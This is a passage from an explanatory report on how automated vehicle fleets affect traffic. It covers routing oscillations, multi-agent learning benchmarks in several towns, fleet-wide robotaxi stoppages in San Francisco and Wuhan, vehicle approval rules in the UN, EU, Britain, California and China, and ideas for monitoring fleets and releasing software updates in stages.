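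Old data have a similar effect. If the app updates its travel times only every third round, 40 cars switch in each of three rounds for every minute of difference in the same travel-time reading. The total of 120 cars per minute of difference is again above the limit.

Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, analysed a continuous version with two equal roads. The swings die out when the delay in the data is below a critical value, but above that value they grow until both roads jam, even though the roads have enough capacity for the traffic. Simulations of individual cars on a small street grid showed the same pattern.

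Krall and colleagues found that showing drivers data averaged over a longer period makes traffic more stable when the data are very old, but less stable when they are nearly current, because an average is itself partly out of date. They also found that giving the data to only some drivers helps, as long as enough drivers still receive them.

Drivers who can change their route at every junction may react faster still. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, show that app users can then swing between two parallel highways indefinitely. In their model, limiting how quickly travellers react restores stability. The model leaves out queues that spread back through junctions, so it can't show whether the swings would end in gridlock.

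### Varga's case against uncoordinated routing

Varga argues that good traffic cannot be guaranteed when each car adapts to real-time data without coordination. Older proofs that routing converges to an equilibrium treat traffic as a continuous flow and assume that drivers repeat the same trip and learn from earlier days. Self-driving cars instead choose routes individually, based on current traffic.

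Varga's online routing game models this. Cars enter a road network one after another, and each uses real-time data to pick its best route. A car's travel time also depends on the choices of cars that enter later, which the data can't include. To measure whether the data help, Varga divides the travel time with real-time data by the travel time without them.

An equilibrium is not guaranteed in this game, and in the worst case the data make trips longer. For example, later cars may find a faster route, catch up with cars that left before them, and cause a jam where the routes meet. These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often such traffic occurs.

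The proposed remedy is for each car to report its chosen route to a central service, which forecasts traffic for the cars that have yet to decide. If cars chose between the two parallel roads one at a time, each would join the road with fewer cars, and the two totals would never differ by more than one. But if 100 cars decide at the same moment, they all see the same forecast and may all choose the same road.

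Varga reports a proof that, for this reason, sharing intentions gives no general guarantee. In one small network where cars decide in sequence, the worst case is only slightly worse than driving without data. Varga conjectures that preventing simultaneous decisions would also limit the swings in larger networks. The method also relies on honest reports, so manufacturers would have to certify that their software submits its true route. If no such method can be verified, Varga sees central control as the only option, although a control centre could fail or become a bottleneck.

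### Ten learners among 22 drivers

In multi-agent reinforcement learning for route choice, several cars learn at the same time, and each is usually rewarded for short trips. When one car tries a different route, it changes the other cars' travel times, so a route may look slow only because other cars were trying it that day.

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers choosing between two routes. The human drivers settled on the shorter one, and their trips averaged 53.1 s. A single learning car soon found the same route. But when 10 cars learned at once, five of the seven learning algorithms failed to settle in 8,000 simulated days (about 22 years). With the worst of them, human drivers' trips averaged 71.5 s. Some algorithms had trouble even with three to five learning cars.

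The other two algorithms settled after long training. When human drivers also kept adjusting their routes, however, they led to a worse traffic state, in which human drivers needed 74 to 78 s. Training in simulation would spare real commuters, but Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough. If so, some of the learning might have to happen on real streets.

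### The URB benchmark

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tested four algorithms on the street networks of two French towns and the German city of Ingolstadt. Human drivers first learned their routes for 200 simulated days. Then 40% of the cars became a learning fleet, which trained for 6,000 days and drove for another 100 without learning. The table gives average trip times in minutes, using the best algorithm for each place and the best of three runs. Under the fixed rule, each fleet car takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads.

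| Place | Drivers | All drivers before the fleet | Learning fleet | Fleet with the fixed rule | Fleet with random routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Arnoult | 222 | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins | 523 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

The fixed rule did better than every learning algorithm in all three places. Only QMIX beat the average from before the fleet was introduced, and only in two of three runs in Saint-Arnoult. Two of the four learning algorithms barely beat random choice anywhere, and training QMIX for 20,000 days brought no real improvement. Replacing every driver in Saint-Arnoult with a learning car did not solve the problem either.

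Akman and colleagues report that human drivers' trips became longer in all cases, but their figures are weak evidence of harm. In Saint-Arnoult, the remaining human drivers averaged about 3.25 minutes whether the fleet used QMIX, the fixed rule or random routes. The average of 3.15 minutes from before the fleet was introduced includes the drivers it replaced, so those who remained may already have had longer trips.

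A single central learner avoids the problem of cars learning against one another. *Learning to Move Cities* (2026) trained one controller to redirect traffic across a simulated network. After 100 training runs, the controller cut total travel time by 51% compared with no control. That baseline is probably easier to beat than drivers who have already settled on good routes.

### Rewarding cars for sparing others delay

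A fleet's effect on other drivers also depends on the behaviour it is rewarded for. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced a third of the simulated drivers with learning cars and found that the effect varied greatly from one reward to another.

One option is to penalise each car for the delay it causes others, known as its marginal cost. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) tried this on the two-route network. To measure the delay a car caused, they simulated a day's traffic, repeated the simulation without that car, and added up the time everyone else saved. With one algorithm, penalising cars for delaying others in the fleet cut the fleet's average trip from 64.1 to 56.8 s and the human drivers'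 from 70.3 to 50.9 s. On this network the equilibrium is also the best plan, which is rare in real cities.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) studied Ingolstadt again in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, with a 40% fleet, a different algorithm and 10,000 days of training. This time the fleet learned faster routes. The table compares travel times with those before the fleet arrived, for each weight the reward gave to marginal cost.

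| Weight on marginal cost | Fleet | Human drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 3.7% shorter | 1.7% longer | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 3.8% shorter | 1.1% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | 2.5% shorter | 1.0% longer | 0.4% shorter |

This is better evidence of harm to human drivers than the benchmark, because it compares drivers' travel times with the same drivers' earlier times. The small weight reduced the harm but did not remove it. Psarou and colleagues also conclude that considerate cars benefit too, but the fleet's extra gain of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than the variation of about 0.7 points between runs.

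An owner might even get longer trips by choosing marginal-cost routing, which takes into account the delay a car causes others. When only the 10% of fleet cars with the greatest influence on traffic used it, their trips became 0.2% longer, while those of the selfish fleet cars became 4.2% shorter.

Making each car count the delay it causes others does not limit how many cars switch roads at once. On the two parallel roads with a 600 to 400 split, one more car delays the others by a total of 6 minutes on the fuller road and 4 on the emptier one. A car that gives this delay full weight therefore compares 22 minutes with 18 instead of 16 with 14. The difference doubles from 2 minutes to 4, so cars that respond in proportion to it would switch twice as often.

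The Ingolstadt experiment could not show such swings after training, because neither the fleet nor the human drivers were still learning from day to day. A test of stability would have to let both keep learning.

### When self-interest helps everyone

*Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about automated cars, which were trained to choose lanes on a simulated 1 km ring with three lanes. Each car's reward was its own speed, minus a penalty for changing lanes. The study looked for collective rationality, which here means that self-interested driving leaves both human-driven and automated cars at least as fast as before.

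They found it in all 12 combinations of traffic density and fleet share, with automated cars making up 25% to 75% of traffic. Learning generally settled after about 1,500 training runs. The automated cars changed lanes less often and gathered in groups, and the maximum traffic flow rose by 90 to 130 cars per lane per hour. The researchers estimate that human drivers received 65% of the benefit.

The benefit comes from assuming that an automated car keeps a time gap of 1 s behind another automated car but 1.25 s behind a human driver. At 20 m/s, each car that joins a group therefore frees 5 m of road. Akman and colleagues deliberately gave automated and human-driven cars the same driving behaviour in their benchmark, so a fleet car gained nothing by sharing a road with other fleet cars.

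The lane-change penalty also discourages switching, much like the limit Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose. A car on the ring gets feedback on a lane change within seconds, whereas the cars in the routing experiments chose a route once a day. The automated cars on the ring all shared one neural network, while many of the routing algorithms trained each car separately. Chen and colleagues left out fully congested traffic, where they did not expect the effect.

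The two sets of studies also judge success differently. Chen and colleagues count a result as beneficial if neither group's average speed falls by more than 4%. By that standard, even the selfish fleet in Ingolstadt would pass, because human drivers' trips became only 1.7% longer.

Nearly all these experiments involve a single fleet, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cars from different manufacturers may behave differently. Suppose three companies each test their software on the two parallel roads. In each test, 40 cars switch roads for every minute of difference in travel time, and the traffic settles. With all three fleets on the same roads, 120 cars switch for every minute of difference and the swings grow, although no company has changed its software.

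## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

When a fleet's cars all switch routes together, trips get longer but the cars keep moving. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have also stopped in large numbers at once and blocked the road. Cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software and rely on the same staff and data connections, so one fault or overload can affect many of them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

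### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 829 robotaxis in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In some cases the software first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that the car can go. These workers advise the car on the safest action but do not take control of it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked during smaller outages. On 20 December its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a sudden rise in requests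 created a backlog.

Waymo (2026) later gave the California regulator a timeline. The table combines that timeline with the city's records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| about 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
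| about 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| about 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stalled cars |

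Waymo reports no notable problems at dark traffic lights in the first hours of the outage. The car near the substation may have stopped for another reason, but city dispatchers were already calling Waymo's emergency hotline from about 3 p.m.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. It at first treated this number as confidential, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were in the area, so this must be the number of stops.

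The city recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports involved more than one car. In seven incidents, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city considers these figures an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline was therefore overloaded at the same time as the confirmation service, and the people who knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine could not get through.

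Waymo attributed the stoppage to a backlog of requests for help from the cars. Several experts had first suspected that the power cut disrupted the mobile network and left the cars without help. Waymo's explanation fits the evidence better, because the requests reached the staff and nearly all the stopped cars later continued, though connections may have failed in some places. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

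### What happens when requests outrun the staff

Waymo did not tell the regulator how many people were answering requests that evening, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day 10 requests arrive every minute, and someone is almost always free. Even at 36 a minute, a car waits only about 8 seconds on average before someone takes its request. Response times in a small outage therefore give little warning of what happens in a large one, when more than 40 requests arrive every minute.

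At 60 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 cars every minute. After 30 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, the staff need another half hour to catch up.

The same limit applies at a junction where the arriving cars need 106% of the green time. Answering requests in a different order can change who waits, but it cannot stop the backlog from growing. Only more staff, faster answers or fewer requests can do that.

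The requests continued for a time after the ride service was suspended, because cars returning to a depot still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. This may be why most of the reports reached the city after the suspension.

### Cars that block other cars

A stalled car also creates new requests, because cars stuck behind it may need the staff's help to get round it. If every 20 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, 600 waiting cars cause 30.

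Suppose power returns in some streets, and the dark lights now cause only 30 requests a minute. The staff could easily handle those, but blocked cars add another 30, so the total is still 60 a minute and the backlog keeps growing as fast as before. If fewer than 200 cars had been waiting when the power returned, they would have added fewer than 10 requests a minute and the backlog would have shrunk. A short overload can therefore clear by itself, but one that lasts slightly longer can cause a jam that continues after the original problem is gone.

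The backlog can't grow forever, because a waiting car doesn't reach any more dark lights. If a fleet of 800 cars sends 60 requests a minute when all of them are moving, and we ignore blocking, the backlog stops growing when about 267 cars are waiting, because the other 533 send only 40 requests a minute. The queue is then stable in the mathematical sense, with a third of the fleet stopped in the road.

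In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He points out that staff might have to free particular cars first, or several at once. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Suppose ten cars are stuck behind one at a dark traffic light. Answering the front car's request would free all eleven. If staff answer the other ten first, nothing moves, and those permissions may be useless by the time the road clears because the situation at the junction has changed.

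If four cars block one another in a circle, the order in which remote workers answer their requests doesn't matter. All four cars have permission to go but no room to move, so someone must recognise the circle and get one car to back up. A remote worker who sees only one car's request and camera images may not notice the circle.

Smith also suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone. He presents this as speculation, and he wrote most of it before Waymo explained the backlog.

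### Waymo's changes and the fireworks jam

Waymo says it has made two changes to how it handles dark traffic lights. An internal alert now goes off when requests about them suddenly increase. In the example, if the alert allowed the company to stop the queue from growing after 5 minutes instead of 30, only 100 cars would be waiting. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information about the situation, so they send fewer requests. Waymo gives no figures for the effect of either change.

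Marking a region also makes every car there depend on the same marking. If someone marked the wrong district, all the cars in it would become less cautious at dark lights at the same moment. A fault in the Nashville speed planner could have affected all its cars in a similar way.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had also set up a system for deciding which problems to deal with first, according to SFCTA. This could help with Smith's problem if the system takes into account which cars block others. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many cars it has per remote worker or how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

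These changes were mainly for power cuts, but the next large disruption in San Francisco had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, crowds left the Presidio, a large park, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic and many people lost mobile phone service. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reports that several cars ran out of charge and crews had to tow them.

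An electric car uses little energy in a jam, but its computers, sensors and air conditioning keep draining the battery. Suppose a robotaxi has 6 kWh left, needs 3 kWh to reach its depot, and uses 2 kW while standing. After an hour and a half it can no longer get back, and after three hours its battery is empty and no remote worker can move it. A tow truck then has to get through the same jam to reach it. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the stranded cars blocked traffic for hours.

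Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants are not enough if 100 cars get stuck at once. It is unclear how much either problem contributed that night. Waymo said only that extreme congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles. The crowds and the closed bridge would have caused a jam anyway, so we can't tell how much of the jam the robotaxis caused.

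### The unexplained stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on main roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars stopped.

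TechNode (2026) reports that some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Passengers could open the doors, but several did not dare to get out into the traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a 20-minute trip that took nearly two hours, and mentions videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped robotaxis. Police reported no injuries.

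The police gave the preliminary cause as a "system failure", a term that could cover almost any fault. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings. On an earnings call in May, Baidu's chief executive Robin Li spoke of "complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not mention Wuhan in that passage, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By September, Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

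The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers. A recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, states as fact that the lost connection triggered an emergency stop but cites no source.

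One passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an employee within seconds, FintecDaily reports. Another pressed it several times, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 phone calls to get through, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). At least one car therefore still had a working phone connection, so a complete failure of the mobile network is unlikely. The accounts are consistent with a fault in Baidu's servers, or with a faulty command or software update sent to many cars.

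Nobody has published how many cars kept driving, either. Caixin puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024. If only about 100 of them stopped, a good explanation would also have to account for the cars that didn't.

Apollo Go returned to some outer districts in August. In November, local authorities were still describing road tests ahead of a gradual return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

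### Learned rules and shared services

In San Francisco, Waymo's software recognised most of the dark traffic lights and crossed the junctions correctly. Waymo does not say whether the rule for when a car asks staff for confirmation is learned or hand-written. If it is learned, the fault in it was at most that it produced too many requests, each of which would have been reasonable for a single car on an ordinary day. People at Waymo decided that cars should wait for an answer and how many staff would be available to respond.

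The known causes of the 4 July stranding were congestion and empty batteries, and nobody has reported that a learned driving rule contributed. Whether one contributed in Wuhan can't be settled until Baidu or the authorities publish the cause. A fault in a neural network that all the cars share could also stop many of them at once, for instance if the network misread something they all encountered.

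Common-cause failures are easy to miss in statistics about single cars. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any given evening, independently of the others. About one car stalls each evening, and 100 practically never stall together. In a second fleet of the same size, no car ever stalls by itself, but a shared server fails on one evening in 1,000, or about once every three years, and the whole fleet stops and blocks the city. Both fleets average one stalled car per evening, and each car works on 99.9% of evenings.

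A company also gains experience with a shared server much more slowly than with its cars. After 100 evenings without trouble, the second company has 100,000 successful car-evenings, but it has tested the server on only 100 evenings. At 95% confidence, the server could still fail on up to 3% of evenings. Adding cars adds car-evenings but no further tests of the server, and each server failure then stops more cars.

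### What a proof about car-following would have covered

Even if every robotaxi in San Francisco had had a valid certificate of string stability, the junction would still have been blocked. The cars behind a robotaxi waiting at a dark light would have responded as they would to any leader that slows to a standstill. They would have braked without amplifying the disturbance and stopped at the right distance, so the proof would have remained correct all evening.

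A proof that automated cars would not collide would have helped somewhat in Wuhan, because the cars it covered would not have hit the stopped robotaxis, but it would not have got traffic moving again.

The missing guarantee is that a stopped car will clear the lane within a stated time, even if the network fails or many other cars need help. A company could try to provide this guarantee by hiring more staff. If all 829 cars in the San Francisco outage area had requested help at once, a team that clears 40 requests a minute would have needed about 21 minutes. Clearing them all within two minutes, at 30 seconds per request, would take more than 200 people. Most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day, and they still could not help a car that had lost its connection.

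The alternative is for the car to clear the lane without help. Smith writes that a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as able to drive without a human backup. 王 (2026) reports in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that a draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own.

This also matters for runtime monitors, which usually override a learned rule by braking. Braking is sensible when one car has a fault, but if a shared fault triggers it in 100 cars, the monitors create the jam even though each worked as designed. The designers would have to give the monitor a second checked action, such as driving slowly to the nearest place outside the traffic lane. On an elevated road without a hard shoulder, that place may be beyond the next exit, and the car would have to get there without its data connection.

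## Approving vehicles and monitoring traffic

Authorities differ on whether a robotaxi company must show that its stopped cars will clear the lane. Under the UN and EU rules, authorities approve a type of vehicle, a design that many identical cars share. These rules mention traffic flow only in general terms. California gives permits to companies, so it can restrict a whole fleet at once.

### The UN rules

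*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. One text is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and the other falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States. The first text, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

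Much of the proposed regulation concerns how the manufacturer works. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, lists requirements for driving, for the manufacturer's safety management and test methods, and for monitoring after the cars are in use. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to meeting records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

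*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft's performance requirements as general and qualitative. If that is right, the draft contained neither a maximum disturbance gain nor a time limit for clearing a lane, since both would be quantitative requirements.

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the UN regulation does deal with unreasonable disruption to traffic. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance that Britain proposed in April 2026 on what this means. Under the proposal, a car may join from an on-ramp, slow down for a traffic light or wait to turn, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. Without this clarification, almost any manoeuvre could count as a disruption. But the guidance concerns how one car affects the road users around it. A car with a gain of 1.007 amplifies each disturbance by only 0.7%,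 which nobody would call unreasonable.

The rules could still change. UNECE planned to refine the guidance for a meeting in September 2026, according to its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that at least two rounds of amendments will follow, with final drafts due by January 2029. Those amendments could add a test for whole lines of cars.

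### "Disruption to the flow of traffic" in EU law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers driverless vehicles in a fixed area or on a fixed route, as well as automated parking. It requires a vehicle to adapt to the traffic around it, for example by "avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic". The vehicle must also anticipate what other road users will do, to keep its speed control "stable" and "low-dynamic".

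The second phrase comes close to describing string stability, but the driving requirements set no numerical limit for it. In the worked example, an assessor could reasonably judge the car with a time gap of 1.5 s to be stable, although a line of 100 such cars doubles a slow disturbance. The numbers that the driving requirements do give apply to a single vehicle. For instance, a car that stops because of a fault should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

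A whole fleet can also block a road while following the rules for that emergency stop. After a serious failure, the car must stop in the safest possible place, taking the surrounding traffic into account. It may drive on only after a human operator or its own checks confirm that the cause is gone. This requirement has no deadline, so if a server fails, 100 cars can stand in the road for hours and all still comply.

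The EU has capped registrations of driverless vehicles at 1,500 per type per year across the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). In March 2026 the Commission made unlimited registrations possible, but only for automated valet parking. The cap does not prevent a company from putting all 1,500 cars in one city.

Parking systems also have the EU's clearest requirement on traffic flow. Their designers must avoid "any negative effect on safety and traffic flow" in the area of operation, where the cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h. The test scenarios for collisions and right of way involve one automated car and an obstacle or another road user. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

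### Britain, California and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most technical requirements to later regulations. It requires the government to set safety principles that aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer. The government must also monitor how the vehicles perform in use.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for driverless testing and for deployment. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, comes closer to a rule for fleets. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to name an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This would help keep more cars from entering a blocked district, but it does little about a car that has already stopped and lost its connection.

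According to UNECE, China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country is writing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The meeting record does not list the additions. The draft Chinese standard on lost connections would address the suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage.

### Responses to fleet incidents

After the Wuhan stoppage, China stopped issuing new permits for automated vehicles. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report from April, says this was at least the second such pause after an incident involving Baidu. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand to other cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not verify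 Bloomberg's report at the time.

AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities were issuing permits again by late July, after a safety review. The pause kept fleets from growing while outsiders did not know what had gone wrong. But Baidu's competitors could hardly check their own systems for the fault without knowing what it was, and outsiders cannot judge whether the review tested for it.

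On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways over a different kind of fault, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which police slow all lanes together. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions near the construction site.

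*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applied to both of Waymo's driverless permits. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere else too, its second such pause of the year.

On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, one over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and one over how they handled manual traffic control (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, including cars that had never made either mistake. Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026) reports that some cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and that one of the recalls still had no fix on 30 November.

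Waymo had recalled thousands of robotaxis earlier in the year after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). One reason the DMV gave for the ban was that vehicles had repeatedly entered these zones despite corrective measures. So a company's correction needs its own road test before anyone can rely on it.

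Both authorities restricted whole fleets, but only after incidents had occurred. They could act because anyone can see a stopped car or a car in a construction zone. But when a traffic wave grows by 0.7% from each car to the next, no car breaks a rule and there is no incident to report.

### Why one pair of cars is not enough

Suppose a software update changes a car's disturbance gain from 0.993 to 1.007. The table shows how a slow speed variation of 5 km/h changes as it passes down a line of identical cars.

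| Cars further back | Variation with a gain of 0.993 | Variation with a gain of 1.007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.97 km/h | 5.04 km/h |
| 10 | 4.66 km/h | 5.36 km/h |
| 50 | 3.52 km/h | 7.09 km/h |
| 100 | 2.48 km/h | 10.04 km/h |

One car back, the speed variation differs by 0.07 km/h between the two versions. If each measurement of the gain has a typical error of 5%, testers need about 200 independent measurements to distinguish 1.007 from 1, and even those would not help if a sensor always read slightly high. After 100 cars, the variation has halved with one version and doubled with the other, so a single wave can show the difference.

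Real lines of cars also include human drivers, but analysts can estimate the effect of the automated cars by comparing lines with different numbers of them. Suppose disturbances grow 1.8-fold along lines of 100 cars of which 10 are automated, and 2-fold along otherwise similar lines of which 30 are. Replacing 20 human drivers therefore multiplies the growth by 1.11, or about 0.5% per driver replaced.

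Roadside cameras can record such lines, as I-24 MOTION does along 6.8 km of motorway. At 10 m/s, a car stays in view for about 11 minutes, long enough for several cycles of a one-minute wave. At 20 m/s, it stays in view for less than six minutes, but the growing disturbances that Lyu and colleagues calculated at that speed take more than nine minutes per cycle. To record those disturbances, researchers need cameras along a longer stretch of road or records from the cars.

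### Data from every company

Automated cars already measure their own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. A traffic wave passes through cars from many manufacturers, so an authority would need records from all of them that include the time, position, lane and software version.

EU law requires a driverless vehicle to log events such as an emergency manoeuvre, a request to a remote operator or a stop after a fault. Each entry includes the position, the time to within a second and the software version. If 100 cars stopped in the same ten minutes, anyone comparing their logs could see that, and could check whether the cars were running the same version. But the required entries do not include a continuous record of speed and gap, so they could not be used to detect a growing wave.

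Under the UN rules, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in use and report safety-relevant occurrences, according to Sidley. This monitoring has the same limitation, because a traffic wave can grow without any single car being involved in a reportable occurrence.

Privacy and trade secrets make wider sharing difficult. A European Commission regulation requires the date and time to be left out when investigators read a driverless vehicle's log together with its crash recorder, so that the data do not identify the vehicle or its owner. Without the date and time, nobody could match the record with those of the surrounding cars. The regulation also doesn't set a common data format for platoons of cars of different makes, because work on a standard was still under way.

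An independent body could collect the detailed records and publish only how much disturbances grow on each road and with each software version. Companies would not have to show their data to competitors, and the body could delete individual trips after the analysis.

### Setting an alarm

Someone also has to decide in advance which readings should trigger action. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis drive day and night, and each one stops and needs help once every 500 hours on average. The fleet then has about two such stops an hour. If the stops are independent, five or more will happen in the same ten-minute period by chance only once or twice a year. An alarm set at five stops would therefore detect a shared fault when 0.5% of the fleet has stopped, with one or two false alarms a year.

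An authority should also count stops across companies. If a power cut stops three cars from each of four companies, no company reaches five stopped cars, but 12 cars are standing in the road.

How a company responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. The company could stop sending cars into the affected area, call in more staff, and have the cars that still work drive to places where they can park, instead of braking every car.

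The alarm for waves would compare how much they grow along similar lines of cars before and after an update. Stop-and-go traffic varies so much from day to day that this comparison may take weeks, so the alarm can catch a harmful update but not in time to prevent the first jams.

### Releasing updates in stages

In a staged release, a company installs new software in a few cars first and in the rest later. This limits the harm from faults that appear quickly in a single car, but it works less well for string stability. If the new version has a gain of 1.007 and 5 cars in every 100 have it, together they increase a disturbance by about 3.5%, which nobody would notice, but if all 100 have it, the disturbance doubles.

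Scattering the updated cars makes the test even weaker. If 5% of the cars on the road are updated, an updated car drives directly behind another updated one only about one time in 20. Lyu and colleagues found that disturbances grew most when many automated cars followed one another. A company should therefore first run the new version in a long unbroken line on a closed track. It could then concentrate the first updated cars on one road with cameras, which would make a jam there more likely but let the company detect it early.

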